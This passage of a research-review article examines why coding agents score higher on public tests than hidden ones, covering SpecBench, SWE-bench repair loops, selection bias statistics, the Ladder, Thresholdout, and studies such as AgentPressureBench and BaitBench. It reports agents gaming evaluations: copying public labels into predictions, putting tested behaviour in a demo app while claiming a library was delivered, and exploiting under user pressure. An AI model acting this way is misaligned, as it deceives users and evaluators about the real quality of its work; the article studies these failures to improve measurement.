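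The fit is also loose: program length accounts for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). With only 30 tasks, the effect of a program's size is hard to separate from the effect of its kind, since the longest programs include compilers, databases and a kernel, whose parts depend heavily on one another. The trend is good reason to distrust a perfect score on the visible tests for a large program, but it can't reliably predict the gap for a new one.

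### A large suite with a blind spot

Zhao and colleagues also ran their compiler tests on Claude's C Compiler, which was not built for SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line program under continuous human supervision. Its development relied on GCC's torture suite, a set of more than 900 C programs that compiler developers use to find bugs, and the compiler passes the whole suite. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones.

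Nearly all the failures occurred because the compiler accepts invalid programs, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The torture suite checks that valid programs run correctly but not that invalid ones produce an error, so more than 900 tests failed to reveal the problem. Sixty-one of SpecBench's 299 hidden compiler tests check that invalid programs are rejected.

The hidden score probably overstates how well this compiler does on unseen tests, because 150 of the hidden tests come from the torture suite. Those tests were hidden from the agents in the main experiment, but this compiler was developed on that suite, so for it they were effectively public. If it passed all 150, as its record suggests, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or two-thirds.

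### Showing the agent more tests

If agents fail on combinations of features because the visible tests never combine them, adding visible tests that do should help. Zhao and colleagues first added visible tests that combine several features, then added more visible tests about as difficult as the hidden ones. They did not change the hidden tests.

The results varied greatly between tasks. Once the agent could see combined tests, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely moved on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that more tests help an agent that can build the combined behaviour and only lacked a signal to do so. When the combinations are hard to implement, the extra tests can require conflicting changes to closely connected code, and the agent may end up with a worse program.

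That explanation is plausible, but the gaps alone don't prove it. Adding visible tests changes the visible score as well as the program, so a gap can shrink because the agent now fails some of the harder visible tests, even if its hidden score stays the same. The database figures also come from those 11 hidden tests, so a change of 26 points is about three tests. Comparing the hidden scores directly is a better way to find out whether extra tests improve a program.

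### Repairing one failure at a time

Many coding agents repeatedly run the tests, read a failure and change the code. This carries the same danger as GenProg, because the quickest way to remove a failure is often a change that handles only the failing case, like the extra line for 1900 in the leap-year function.

SWE-bench hides the tests that grade a fix, so many systems have a language model write substitute tests from the issue description. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often fixes that pass these substitutes fail the hidden tests. The study used 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified and two models that are now well behind the frontier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. One existing system wrote a fix for each issue and another wrote a test. With Claude, 229 fixes passed the generated test on the first attempt, but 50 of these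 failed the hidden tests, an overfitting rate of 21.8%. With GPT-4o, the rate was 33.0%.

The researchers then put the remaining fixes through a repair loop. The model received the generated test, the relevant code and records of the test run, and could change either the code or the test for up to 15 rounds. With Claude, 22 of the 220 remaining fixes eventually passed their generated tests, but 14 of them failed the hidden ones. With GPT-4o, 13 of the 22 fixes that passed their generated tests failed the hidden ones. Passing the generated test was therefore much weaker evidence of a correct fix after the loop than before it. Part of the difference may arise because the loop included only issues whose first fix had failed the generated test, and these were probably harder.

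Even the eight successes with Claude overstate the loop's net gain, which was five issues out of 220. One of the eight fixes had already passed the hidden tests before the loop began, and the loop broke two other fixes that had been correct.

Hiding the generated test from the model did not clearly help. When Claude learned only that its fix had failed, 14 fixes eventually passed the generated test, and eight of those (57%) failed the hidden tests, compared with 64% when Claude could read the test and all other details. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 59% to 69% when these were hidden. Both differences amount to only a few programs. As with the students and their grader, pass or fail results alone were enough to guide changes towards a particular test.

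In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues gave the repair loop the real grading tests. Of the fixes that then passed these tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke something that the project's older tests check. Claude resolved only 14 more of the 449 issues when it could see the grading tests, so a lack of good tests was evidently not these models' main difficulty.

The study also found that low test coverage may be a warning sign of overfitting. Among Claude's fixes that passed their generated tests, the median share of changed lines that the test ran was 100% for correct fixes and below 80% for overfitted ones. Errors can easily survive in code that no test has run, and an agent can measure this coverage without access to any hidden test.

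### Writing code without visible tests

Visible tests might be worth these risks if models needed them to understand a task. In *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, Silva and Perera (2026) tested two models on 80 LiveCodeBench problems published after March 2025, later than both models' training cutoffs. They had each model solve every problem three times, with and without the worked examples in the problem description.

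| Model | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 40.8% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.4% | 62.9% |

Both models did slightly better without the examples, but the runs varied by several points. To keep the problems solvable, Silva and Perera replaced the examples with general descriptions of the input and output formats, and those descriptions may themselves have improved the scores. On the easy problems, GPT-5 mini scored higher with the examples (83.3%) than without them (75.9%).

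They also compared two systems that revise their code. CodeSIM runs each program on the public tests, has the model trace through any failures, and accepts the program once those tests pass. In DryRUN, which Silva and Perera built, the model invents its own inputs and works through the program line by line without running it, always for two rounds. DryRUN did slightly better with GPT-5 mini (67.5% against 64.2%) and somewhat worse with Gemini 3 Flash (69.6% against 74.6%). On hard problems, CodeSIM more often finished with a program that passed the public tests and failed the hidden ones, probably because it stops revising even a wrong program once the public tests pass.

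Weaker models may still need the tests. With a 7-billion-parameter model, CodeSIM solved 13 of the 18 easy problems and DryRUN only 6, because the model made frequent syntax errors and could not reliably follow DryRUN's instructions. Visible tests also helped Codex in 2021, when they were used only to discard wrong programs. They cause problems when a system treats passing them as proof that the work is finished.

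### Building to the test

The programs described so far would have failed better tests of the same kind. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found programs that passed every test but still weren't what the user asked for. They gave coding agents a working web data table written with the React framework and asked for the same behaviour in Angular, another framework. The instructions required a library of parts that other programmers could build into their own applications.

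The researchers graded the result with 222 tests that operate a web page in a browser, for example by sorting or resizing a column. A library has no page, so the tests need a small demonstration application that uses it. The study covered two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. In some runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the others, it could run them and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Half of the runs with access included a warning to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The other half omitted this warning and gave somewhat less guidance overall.

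Besides the score, the researchers checked whether the table's selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation each came from the library or from the demonstration application's own copy of the behaviour.

| Model | Access to the tests | Scores out of 222 | Runs that bypassed the library for at least one function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
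| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | With warning | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without warning | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

Agents without access to the tests built real but incomplete libraries. When agents had access, their scores were almost perfect, except in the one run where the agent never used the tests (161). But in seven of the 12 runs with access, the agent put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration application, and the library's version was unused or missing. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent wrote a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, but still listed reusable parts in its final message as something it had delivered.

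Ma and colleagues confirmed these findings by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, they replaced the library's resizing code with code that does nothing, and the program still passed all 29 resizing tests. When they made the same change to a Claude library, which the application did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed.

Access to the tests also helped. In four of its six runs with access, the Claude agent produced a library that handled all four functions and passed all 222 tests, well above its best score without access. But none of these four runs included unit tests or the file needed to publish the library, which the 222 tests didn't cover. Every Claude run without access included both. The study covered only 18 runs, two agents and one task, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

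A hidden tier of similar browser tests would not have caught the problem, because such tests never check where the behaviour comes from. The copied behaviour in the demonstration application is correct, so it would probably pass unseen tests of sorting and resizing as well. In the runs without access, the agents had not built demonstration applications, so the researchers wrote small ones and connected them to each library. If evaluators did this for every submission, an agent could pass only by putting the behaviour in the library.

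## How repeated attempts inflate a public score

The inflated scores discussed so far all came from faulty programs. Trying many systems and reporting the best result can also inflate a public score, even when every program is a genuine attempt to solve the task and nobody has read a test.

### The best of a hundred variants

Suppose a team builds 100 variants of a coding agent by changing its prompt, its tools or its number of retries, and runs each variant once on 200 public tasks. Unknown to the team, none of the changes makes a difference. Every variant has a true solve rate of 50%, which means that it would solve half of an endless supply of similar tasks. On any particular 200 tasks, luck moves the score up or down. The typical size of this movement, the standard error, is

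$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{200}}\approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of 100 scores lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the truth, so the team can expect its best variant to score about 59%. With only five variants, the best would score about 54%. On fresh tasks, the winner goes back to 50%, because its lead consisted entirely of luck with the old ones.

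Statisticians call this selection bias. The average of all 100 scores is accurate, but the score the team reports is misleading because they picked it for being high. The table gives the expected score of the best variant when every variant's true rate is 50%.

| Variants tried | 200 tasks | 500 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 54.1% | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| 100 | 58.9% | 55.6% | 52.8% |
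| 1,000 | 61.5% | 57.2% | 53.6% |

With 200 tasks, trying 1,000 variants instead of 100 inflates the public score by less than three additional points. Increasing the number of tasks from 200 to 2,000 removes about two-thirds of the inflation.

Rerunning the winning agent on the same 200 tasks corrects only part of the error. An agent's answers vary from run to run, so a second run removes the advantage of a lucky first one, but tasks that happened to suit the agent will still raise its score.

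Real variants rarely have independent errors. Two versions of one agent mostly solve the same tasks, so a sample that is unusually easy for one is usually easy for the other too. If the errors of every pair of variants have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. With ρ = 0.75, it falls by half, from 8.9 points to 4.4. The error that the variants share can still make all their scores too high or too low, but it doesn't affect which variant scores highest.

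Real variants also differ in quality, and then picking the best does some good. Let σ be the standard error and τ the standard deviation of the variants' true solve rates. If both the rates and the errors follow a bell curve, the share of the winner's lead that is real is, on average,

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If τ is also 3.5 points, half of the lead is real. The best of 100 variants scores about 62.5%, and its true rate is about 56%. If τ is only one point, the winner scores about 59%, and its true rate is just under 51%. The winner's public score was almost the same when the variants were identical, so the team cannot tell from a high score alone whether it has found a better agent.

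Selecting attempts by their public score favours exploits as well as luck, because both can raise that score. In SpecBench, for example, the search kept a lookup table instead of a working compiler.

### What each further attempt costs

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of *n* independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. If a system has a true solve rate *p* and scores $\hat p$ on *n* tasks that played no part in choosing it, then

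$$\Pr\left(|\hat p-p|>\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, extend this to *k* systems with the union bound. The chance that at least one of the *k* scores is off by more than ε cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the right-hand side becomes $2ke^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. If we set this equal to a tolerated risk δ and solve for ε, we get

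$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 200 tasks and a 5% risk, the margin of error is 9.6 points for one system, 14.4 points for 100 systems, and 18.0 points for 10,000. These margins are wider than the typical errors in the example because they have to hold for any true solve rate. They grow slowly with extra attempts because they depend on the number of systems only through its logarithm. The team needs about 450 tasks to give 100 systems the same 9.6-point margin that one system has with 200.

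The bound holds even if the systems' errors are correlated, but only if the team chooses all *k* systems without using any score on these tasks. Developers usually break this condition by looking at the last score before deciding what to try next, which is adaptive reuse of the tests.

Suppose the team learns only whether each attempt beat the one before, and that answer determines its next attempt. Each answer can double the number of possible next systems, so after *k* answers there are up to $2^k$. Which system the team ends up with now depends on the tasks, so the union bound has to cover every possible system. The logarithm of $2^k$ is proportional to *k*, so the margin grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. After 100 yes-or-no answers on 200 tasks, the margin is about 43 points, which is too wide to guarantee much.

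Blum and Hardt describe a "boosting attack" that produces errors of this order, so the larger margin is not just a weakness of the proof. Imagine a test of 200 true-or-false questions whose answers are secret. An attacker submits 100 sheets of random guesses, keeps the sheets that score at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. On average, the kept sheets match the secret answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined sheet scores about 65%, compared with 59% for the best single sheet, although the attacker has learned nothing that would help with other questions.

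*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example has 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, then builds a classifier that takes a vote of the 500 with the strongest training correlations. This classifier scores more than 63% on the holdout set, although the standard error of a score on 10,000 examples is only half a percentage point.

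A developer does something similar by trying many small prompt changes, keeping each one that raised the public score and then combining them. The effects of prompt changes do not add up as neatly as votes, so the inflation may well be smaller.

### The Ladder

This is hard to prevent while still scoring every system accurately. Blum and Hardt cite proofs that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can accurately score many more than *n*² adaptively chosen systems. Their method, the Ladder, avoids the problem by tracking only the best score so far.

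The Ladder compares each new submission's score with the current best. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed margin η, the Ladder rounds it to a multiple of η and reports it as the new best. Otherwise it reports the old best again. With a margin of four points and a current best of 52%, it reports 52% for a submission that scores 55% and 56% for one that scores 57%.

Small, lucky gains therefore give the contestant no information. The announced score can rise only about 1/η times, or 25 times with a four-point margin, so there are far fewer possible sequences of replies than $2^k$. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the error in the best score is at most of the order

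$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

with high probability and however the contestant chooses the *k* submissions. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even for systems fixed in advance.

These results assume that the test examples are independent draws from one source, and they are useful mainly for very large test sets. For 100 submissions, a total error of ten points and a 5% risk, the theorem requires more than 30,000 tasks. The Ladder also does not remove the selection bias in the 100-variant example. If a lucky variant scores 59%, the announced best score will be close to 59%.

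A good margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it from the data. A submission must beat the current best by more than the standard error of the difference between their scores. When Blum and Hardt tried the boosting attack on this version with 4,000 secret labels, the leaderboard's error stayed within the range expected by chance from random submissions, while an ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate.

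They then replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few swaps in the top ten. The contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already accurate, but it doesn't show that the contest needed the Ladder.

A contestant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder's protection by collecting separate feedback through each one. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team that runs many agents, each with its own Ladder, and pools their results would have the same problem.

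### The reusable holdout

An analyst can use the reusable holdout to answer a wider range of questions. In the version that Dwork and colleagues call Thresholdout, the analyst can study the training data freely but can consult the holdout only through an algorithm. For a coding agent, the public tasks would serve as the training data and the hidden tasks as the holdout.

Each time the analyst asks for an average, such as the share of tasks that a variant solves, the algorithm computes it on both the training set and the holdout. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, the algorithm returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that the holdout average is close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus random noise and deducts one from a budget *B*. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The algorithm also adds a little noise to the threshold,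 so the analyst cannot work out its exact value.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for releasing statistics that reveal very little about any single record. An analyst who can learn little about individual holdout examples cannot fit a system to them. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their coin-flip simulation with Thresholdout and a four-point threshold, the classifier no longer overfitted the holdout. In a second simulation, 20 of the attributes did carry some information, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

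For *m* questions, an error of at most τ and a risk of β, the number of holdout examples required is of the order

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}.$$

The bound again depends on the logarithm of the number of questions, so the analyst can ask a huge number of them as long as few reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, notes that the method can handle only about *n*² "bad" hypotheses, meaning those that reveal overfitting.

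The formula also leaves out a large constant. With the proof's settings, answering 100 questions with a tolerance of ten points, a 5% risk and a budget of one takes more than a million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say these settings are not meant for direct use, and their simulations used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires.

Coding benchmarks don't fit the proof's assumptions well. The proof requires independent holdout examples, but tasks from the same repository have much in common. If the hidden tasks are harder than the public ones, as the commercial tasks in SWE-bench Pro may be, even an agent that hasn't overfit to the public tasks will score much lower on the hidden ones, and that gap will use up the budget.

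### Kaggle and ImageNet

The largest studies of real competitions found that the overfitting possible in theory mostly did not occur. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the public and private parts of the test sets in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Contestants saw their private scores only at the end.

In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores rose together almost one for one. The exception had a flawed split between public and private test data. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the two scores usually differed by less than one percentage point. The differences among top submissions were larger in two other competitions, one with only 90 public test examples and one with data from only seven people.

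There were some signs of adaptation. In three of the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, large differences between public and private scores were more common than a random split would produce. These differences were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions. However, the random-split calculation treats submissions as unrelated, and it detects even trivial differences when test sets are very large.

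*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describe new test sets for two image collections that researchers had reused for years, built by closely following the original collection procedures. Classifiers' accuracy dropped significantly on both, but the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, the later and better models should have lost some of their lead. The ImageNet paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images rather than overfitting.

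Blum and Hardt suggest one reason why reusing a holdout may do so little damage. People who use it only to check whether their latest system clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's leaderboard algorithm. Similar models also make similar errors, so choosing the one with the highest score favors lucky results less.

The size of the test sets matters too. The accuracy-scored competition with the most submissions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples, so the standard error was at most 0.1 points. Even if all the submissions had been equally good and their errors independent, the luckiest would have scored only about 0.4 points too high. A boosting attack with that many submissions could add about eight points on yes-or-no labels. The Kaggle results are therefore good evidence that contestants do not behave like the attacker, but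 we can learn little from them about ordinary selection on small benchmarks.

### From contestants to automated search

A benchmark of 200 tasks has a standard error about 35 times as large as that competition's, closer to that of the Kaggle outlier with 90 public examples than to that of a typical competition. An automated search can also try many variants quickly and keep even tiny gains, whereas a person might dismiss a half-point improvement as noise. If the search can read the logs of individual tasks, it gets much more information than the single number Kaggle gave contestants.

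On the other hand, variants of one agent probably have strongly correlated errors, and some changes a search finds are real improvements. The Kaggle and ImageNet studies did not examine automated searches over coding agents, so they do not show how these effects balance.

Two experiments from 2026 come closer. In both, agents worked to raise a public score while researchers measured performance on data the agents never saw. But the agents could also access the public answers, so most of the inflation in these experiments was not caused by luck, as it was in the 100-variant example.

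### AgentPressureBench

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, studied what happens when a user keeps asking an agent for a better score. They began with a small trial in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program to predict people's income bracket. The agents had 600 training examples and 200 public evaluation examples, all labeled, and the researchers kept another 200 private. After each attempt, a simulated user reported the public accuracy and asked for a higher score.

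All ten runs reached 100% on the public examples within ten rounds, while private accuracy averaged about 81%. The agents had used the public labels directly. If they had instead kept the best of ten programs that did not exploit those labels, each with a true accuracy of 81% and independent errors, selection would have raised the public score by only about four points.

The main benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine-learning tasks adapted mostly from Kaggle competitions. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, for 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds each. A smaller model flagged suspicious rounds, and GPT-5.4 then judged whether the code in them exploited the public labels. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 92.1% of the rounds they checked, and most of its errors were missed exploits.

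The paper's results section reports 403 exploitative runs, or about 30%, although its conclusion gives 462. Every task had at least one, and 12 of the 13 agents exploited the labels at least once. Agents with better private scores tended to exploit them more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30.

The researchers also sorted the 1,107 exploitative rounds by method. Some rounds used more than one.

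| Method | Share of exploitative rounds |
|---|---|
| Copying the public labels into the predictions | 52.6% |
| Training on the public labels | 47.0% |
| Another exploit | 14.4% |
| Tuning settings on the public labels | 9.6% |

Only tuning resembles the selection in the 100-variant example, because the agent tries several settings and keeps the one with the best public score. Copying labels doesn't depend on luck or repeated attempts, so adding test examples would not reduce its effect. In one task on recognising historical Japanese characters, Claude Opus 4.6 converted the public labels into predictions and got a public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00.

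Repeated requests still affected when an agent turned to a shortcut. In a smaller experiment, four agents each attempted three tasks once under each level of pressure. With mild encouragement, the first exploit came after an average of 19.67 rounds. With insistent demands for "a clear score jump", it came after 4.08. With abusive messages, it came after 12.17, later than with insistent demands despite the greater pressure.

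An explicit ban on using the public labels for training, tuning or prediction reduced the number of exploitative runs from 12 of 12 to 1 of 12. Merely describing the labels as part of a held-out test set reduced it to 9 of 12.

### BaitBench

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built synthetic tasks in which they knew exactly how a public score could rise without a real improvement. Each of the three tasks has a training set, a public test set and a hidden test set without the shortcut:

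- In the entity-overlap task, several examples come from the same source, such as one user or device. Each source shifts its target values by a fixed random amount. An agent can estimate the shift from the training examples and apply it to public examples from the same source, but the hidden examples come from new sources.
- In the near-duplicate task, every public example has near-copies in the training set with exactly the same target. The hidden examples have no such copies.
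- In the no-signal task, the labels are coin flips, so no method can truly exceed 50% accuracy.

Seven agents worked on versions of the task with 100, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, a fifth of them in the public test set. They had instructions to keep revising their program and to retain each change that improved the public score, and they could use the public labels only through the official scoring program. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged whether each final program involved reward hacking, meaning that its public score rose in a way that missed the task's real aim.

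The rate averaged 57.1% across the two judges. It was 82.5% on the entity-overlap task, 72.5% on the near-duplicate task and 16.3% on the no-signal task. A general warning against leakage and other shortcuts lowered the overall rate from 60.2% to 54.0%, a much smaller effect than the explicit ban had in AgentPressureBench. The difference in wording may not fully explain this gap, because the two studies also used different tasks and agents.

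Prasad and colleagues compared the public-hidden gaps of the two groups. The no-signal task is scored by accuracy, and the other two by root-mean-square error, which measures how far predictions miss. A positive gap means the result was worse on the hidden data. Two judges assessed each run, so the counts are of judgements rather than runs.

| Measure | Verdict | Judgements | Median gap | Worse on hidden data |
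|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hacked | 135 | 0.250 | 96.3% |
| Accuracy | Not hacked | 689 | 0.005 | 69.4% |
| Prediction error | Hacked | 1,076 | 1.005 | 100.0% |
| Prediction error | Not hacked | 340 | 0.012 | 72.4% |

The difference is striking but partly circular, because the judges saw the hidden scores before deciding. Prasad and colleagues therefore call the comparison a coherence check, not independent validation.

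In the entity-overlap and near-duplicate tasks, the large gaps come from the planted shortcuts. A program that looks up the related training examples gets the full benefit on its first attempt, so selection may lead an agent to keep that program but does not create the inflation.

The no-signal task is much closer to the 100-variant example, because every honest classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. In its smallest version, the public test set has only 20 examples, and the best of about 50 random classifiers would score 75% on average. That 25-point gap would equal the median for hacked runs, without any copied labels. With 20,000 public examples, the same 50 attempts would add less than one point.

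Selection may not explain all the gaps in this task, because agents often read the public labels and used them to compare models or search for combinations. But in all 41 runs that both judges called hacked, the evidence was in the course of the run, not in the submitted code, which is consistent with an agent searching until something scored well. The judges also found these cases hard to classify. One flagged 11.7% of the no-signal runs and the other 21.0%, largely because they disagreed about how large a gap could be noise.

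The runs judged honest may also contain a little selection bias. About 70% of them did worse on the hidden data, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. Their median gap in accuracy was only half a point, though, and the judges had probably put many runs with large gaps in the other group.

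## What a gap between public and hidden scores means

When a system scores lower on the hidden tier than on the public one, we can conclude that it overfitted only if four other conditions hold. The difference must be too large to be chance. The two tiers must be equally hard for a system that nobody tuned on either. The hidden tests must check only what the specification requires, and they must accept every program that meets it. If any of these conditions fails, a gap can appear without test-specific fitting, meaning changes that raise the score on particular tests without bringing the program closer to the specification. Zhao and colleagues call the difference a reward hacking gap, a name that assumes the system overfitted.

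### Two explanations for ten points

Suppose an agent solves 70% of 1,000 public tasks and 60% of 1,000 hidden ones. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{1000}+\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{1000}}\approx 0.021,$$

or 2.1 percentage points. A gap of ten points is almost five times as large, so chance is a poor explanation. With only 100 tasks in each tier, the standard error would be 6.7 points, and the same gap could well be luck.

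If chance has been ruled out, a gap between an agent's public and hidden scores still has at least two possible explanations. The hidden tasks may be harder for every agent, or the team may have tuned its agent to the public tasks in ways that don't help elsewhere. Either explanation can produce the same pair of scores. To distinguish between them, the team can run the version of the agent from before the tuning on both sets of tasks.

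| Version | If hidden tasks are harder: public | hidden | If the agent fits the public tasks: public | hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| After tuning | 70% | 60% | 70% | 60% |

Suppose an agent scores ten points higher on the public tasks than on the hidden ones after tuning. If the gap exists because the hidden tasks are harder, the version from before tuning has the same gap, and tuning raised both scores equally. If the gap exists because tuning fit the agent to the public tasks, the earlier version has no gap, and tuning raised only the public score. The two explanations can therefore be distinguished by how much the gap grew during tuning, which is zero in the first case and ten points in the second. Real cases are probably mixtures, and growth of six points would suggest that a little over half of the gap came from tuning.

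This control needs many tasks because the change in the gap combines the errors of four scores. If those errors are independent, the change has a standard error of about three points with 1,000 tasks in each tier and about seven with 200. The standard error is smaller when both versions solve mostly the same tasks.

The control also assumes that harder tasks lower both versions' scores by the same number of points, which may not be true if one version is much better than the other. Testing several unrelated systems helps, because if all their scores drop but their ranking stays the same, as on the new ImageNet images, the hidden tasks are probably harder. A second assumption is that the old version had no special advantage on the public tier, which is false if the model memorised public solutions in training.

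Even a good control cannot distinguish deliberate tuning to the public tests from lucky selection among many variants, because both raise the public score without changing the hidden score.

### Equal difficulty and shared blind spots

Assigning tests to the public and hidden sets at random should make the two sets equally difficult on average. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) did this in *EVILGENIE* with 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. For each problem, they hid a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, and let the agent see the rest.

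However, if the original test suite never checks a certain kind of input, neither the public nor the hidden tests will check it. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote three programs that used a shortcut instead of a general solution and still passed every public and hidden test.

SpecBench's hidden tests combine features, so they can find errors that no random sample of the visible tests would reveal. But combining features is harder than building them separately, whether or not an agent has seen the tests. A useful control would be an agent that works from the specification alone, without seeing any tests. If it passed 80% of the visible suite and 50% of the hidden one, overfitting could not explain the 30-point gap.

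### Hidden tests and hidden requirements

A benchmark can fairly hide its tests as long as its specification states every requirement they check. Suppose an agent must write a tool that saves a table in several common text formats. If the specification names JSON, CSV and YAML but the visible tests cover only JSON and CSV, a hidden YAML test is fair, and an agent that left out YAML probably built only what the visible tests checked. If the specification names only JSON and CSV, the same YAML test is unfair, and nearly every agent will fail it, whether or not it fitted its code to the visible tests. Both cases produce the same gap between public and hidden scores, so distinguishing them requires comparing the tests with the specification.

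Specifications often leave out requirements that their writers expect any reader to assume. *TestJack* (2026), which describes a method for auditing coding benchmarks, divides the behaviour of a reference solution into stated, implied and incidental. In the export tool, YAML support is stated if the specification mentions it. Keeping accented letters intact is implied, since nobody wants an export that damages the text. Alphabetical column order is incidental if the reference solution just happens to write the columns that way. A correct program must have the stated behaviour but doesn't need the incidental behaviour.

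Implied behaviour is the difficult category. TestJack's method treats an unstated requirement as ambiguous if more than half of the models skipped it. This is practical, but the majority can be wrong because, as the paper notes, models may all misread a task in the same way.

Shared failures are still a useful warning. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on electric power engineering problems, recommends checking any task that every agent fails for a likely defect in the specification or grading program. Its developers found unstated conventions, field descriptions that didn't match the expected values, and comparisons that rejected acceptable answers. They confirmed each defect by correcting the specification and watching the agents recover. The same experiment can test any suspected hidden requirement. If adding the requirement to the specification and rerunning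 the agents closes the gap, with nothing else changed, then its omission was the cause.

Sometimes every model fails because the task is hard. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a benchmark in which two models failed about one in five specifications on all 16 attempts. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol examined specifications that both models had failed, looking for behaviour that the hidden tests require but the text omits. If they found none and the reference solution passed the tests, the task stayed in the benchmark as "hard but fair". The reference solution alone was not enough, because it shows that a program can pass the tests but not that someone could write such a program from the specification. A later review rewrote 22.7% of the specifications, so the early judgements were not final.

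In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a project in stages, most failures on hidden tests seem to be real errors. A check of 60 failed stages identified the first expectation each program missed. In 34 stages, a current or earlier specification stated the expectation explicitly. It followed from those specifications in 12 stages and from the code the agent started with in 14. None of these expectations was arbitrary if we expect an agent to read the existing code and remember earlier instructions.

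### Names the solver has to guess

Missing function and class names are a particular problem, because a test that imports one fails before it checks any behaviour. In 228 FeatureArc stages, the agent's own code kept the hidden suite from compiling, and 61.4% of these cases involved a mismatched interface, such as a missing name or a wrong parameter type. But roughly three-quarters of the missing names were in specifications the agents had been given, 44.1% in the current stage's specification and another 30.5% in an earlier one.

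In SWE-bench, by contrast, the solver was never told to name a function `get_annotation`. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) notes that this problem especially affects benchmarks that require new features, because the new names may appear nowhere in the existing code. Several benchmarks therefore add hints based on the reference solution and its tests. With too few hints, the agent has to guess, but too many can reveal the solution. The paper's method, DefUse, focuses on the names through which the program and its tests interact.

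*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of SWE-bench Pro's public set, found this second problem in the original. Its audit treats very long lists of requirements as a sign of leakage, because they often transcribed the reference solution. Even if its hidden tests are fair, a benchmark with such lists may be a poor measure of whether an agent can design anything itself.

*E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from scratch, has a workable rule. Its developers write the hidden tests before the specification, then check each assertion against it. If a test depends on a choice that the specification leaves open, they either state the choice or relax the test to accept any reasonable one. Adding "support YAML" to the export task would fix it without specifying how to write the code.

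### How often the tests are wrong

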